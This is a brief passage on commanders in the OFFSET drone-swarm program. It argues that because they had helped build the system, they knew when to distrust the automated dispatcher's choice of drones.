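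A commander would need to know what the designer had assumed. The OFFSET commanders had an unusual advantage because they had helped build the system, so they knew when not to trust the dispatcher's choice of drones. A commander who had only learned to use the plays might have let the dispatcher choose.
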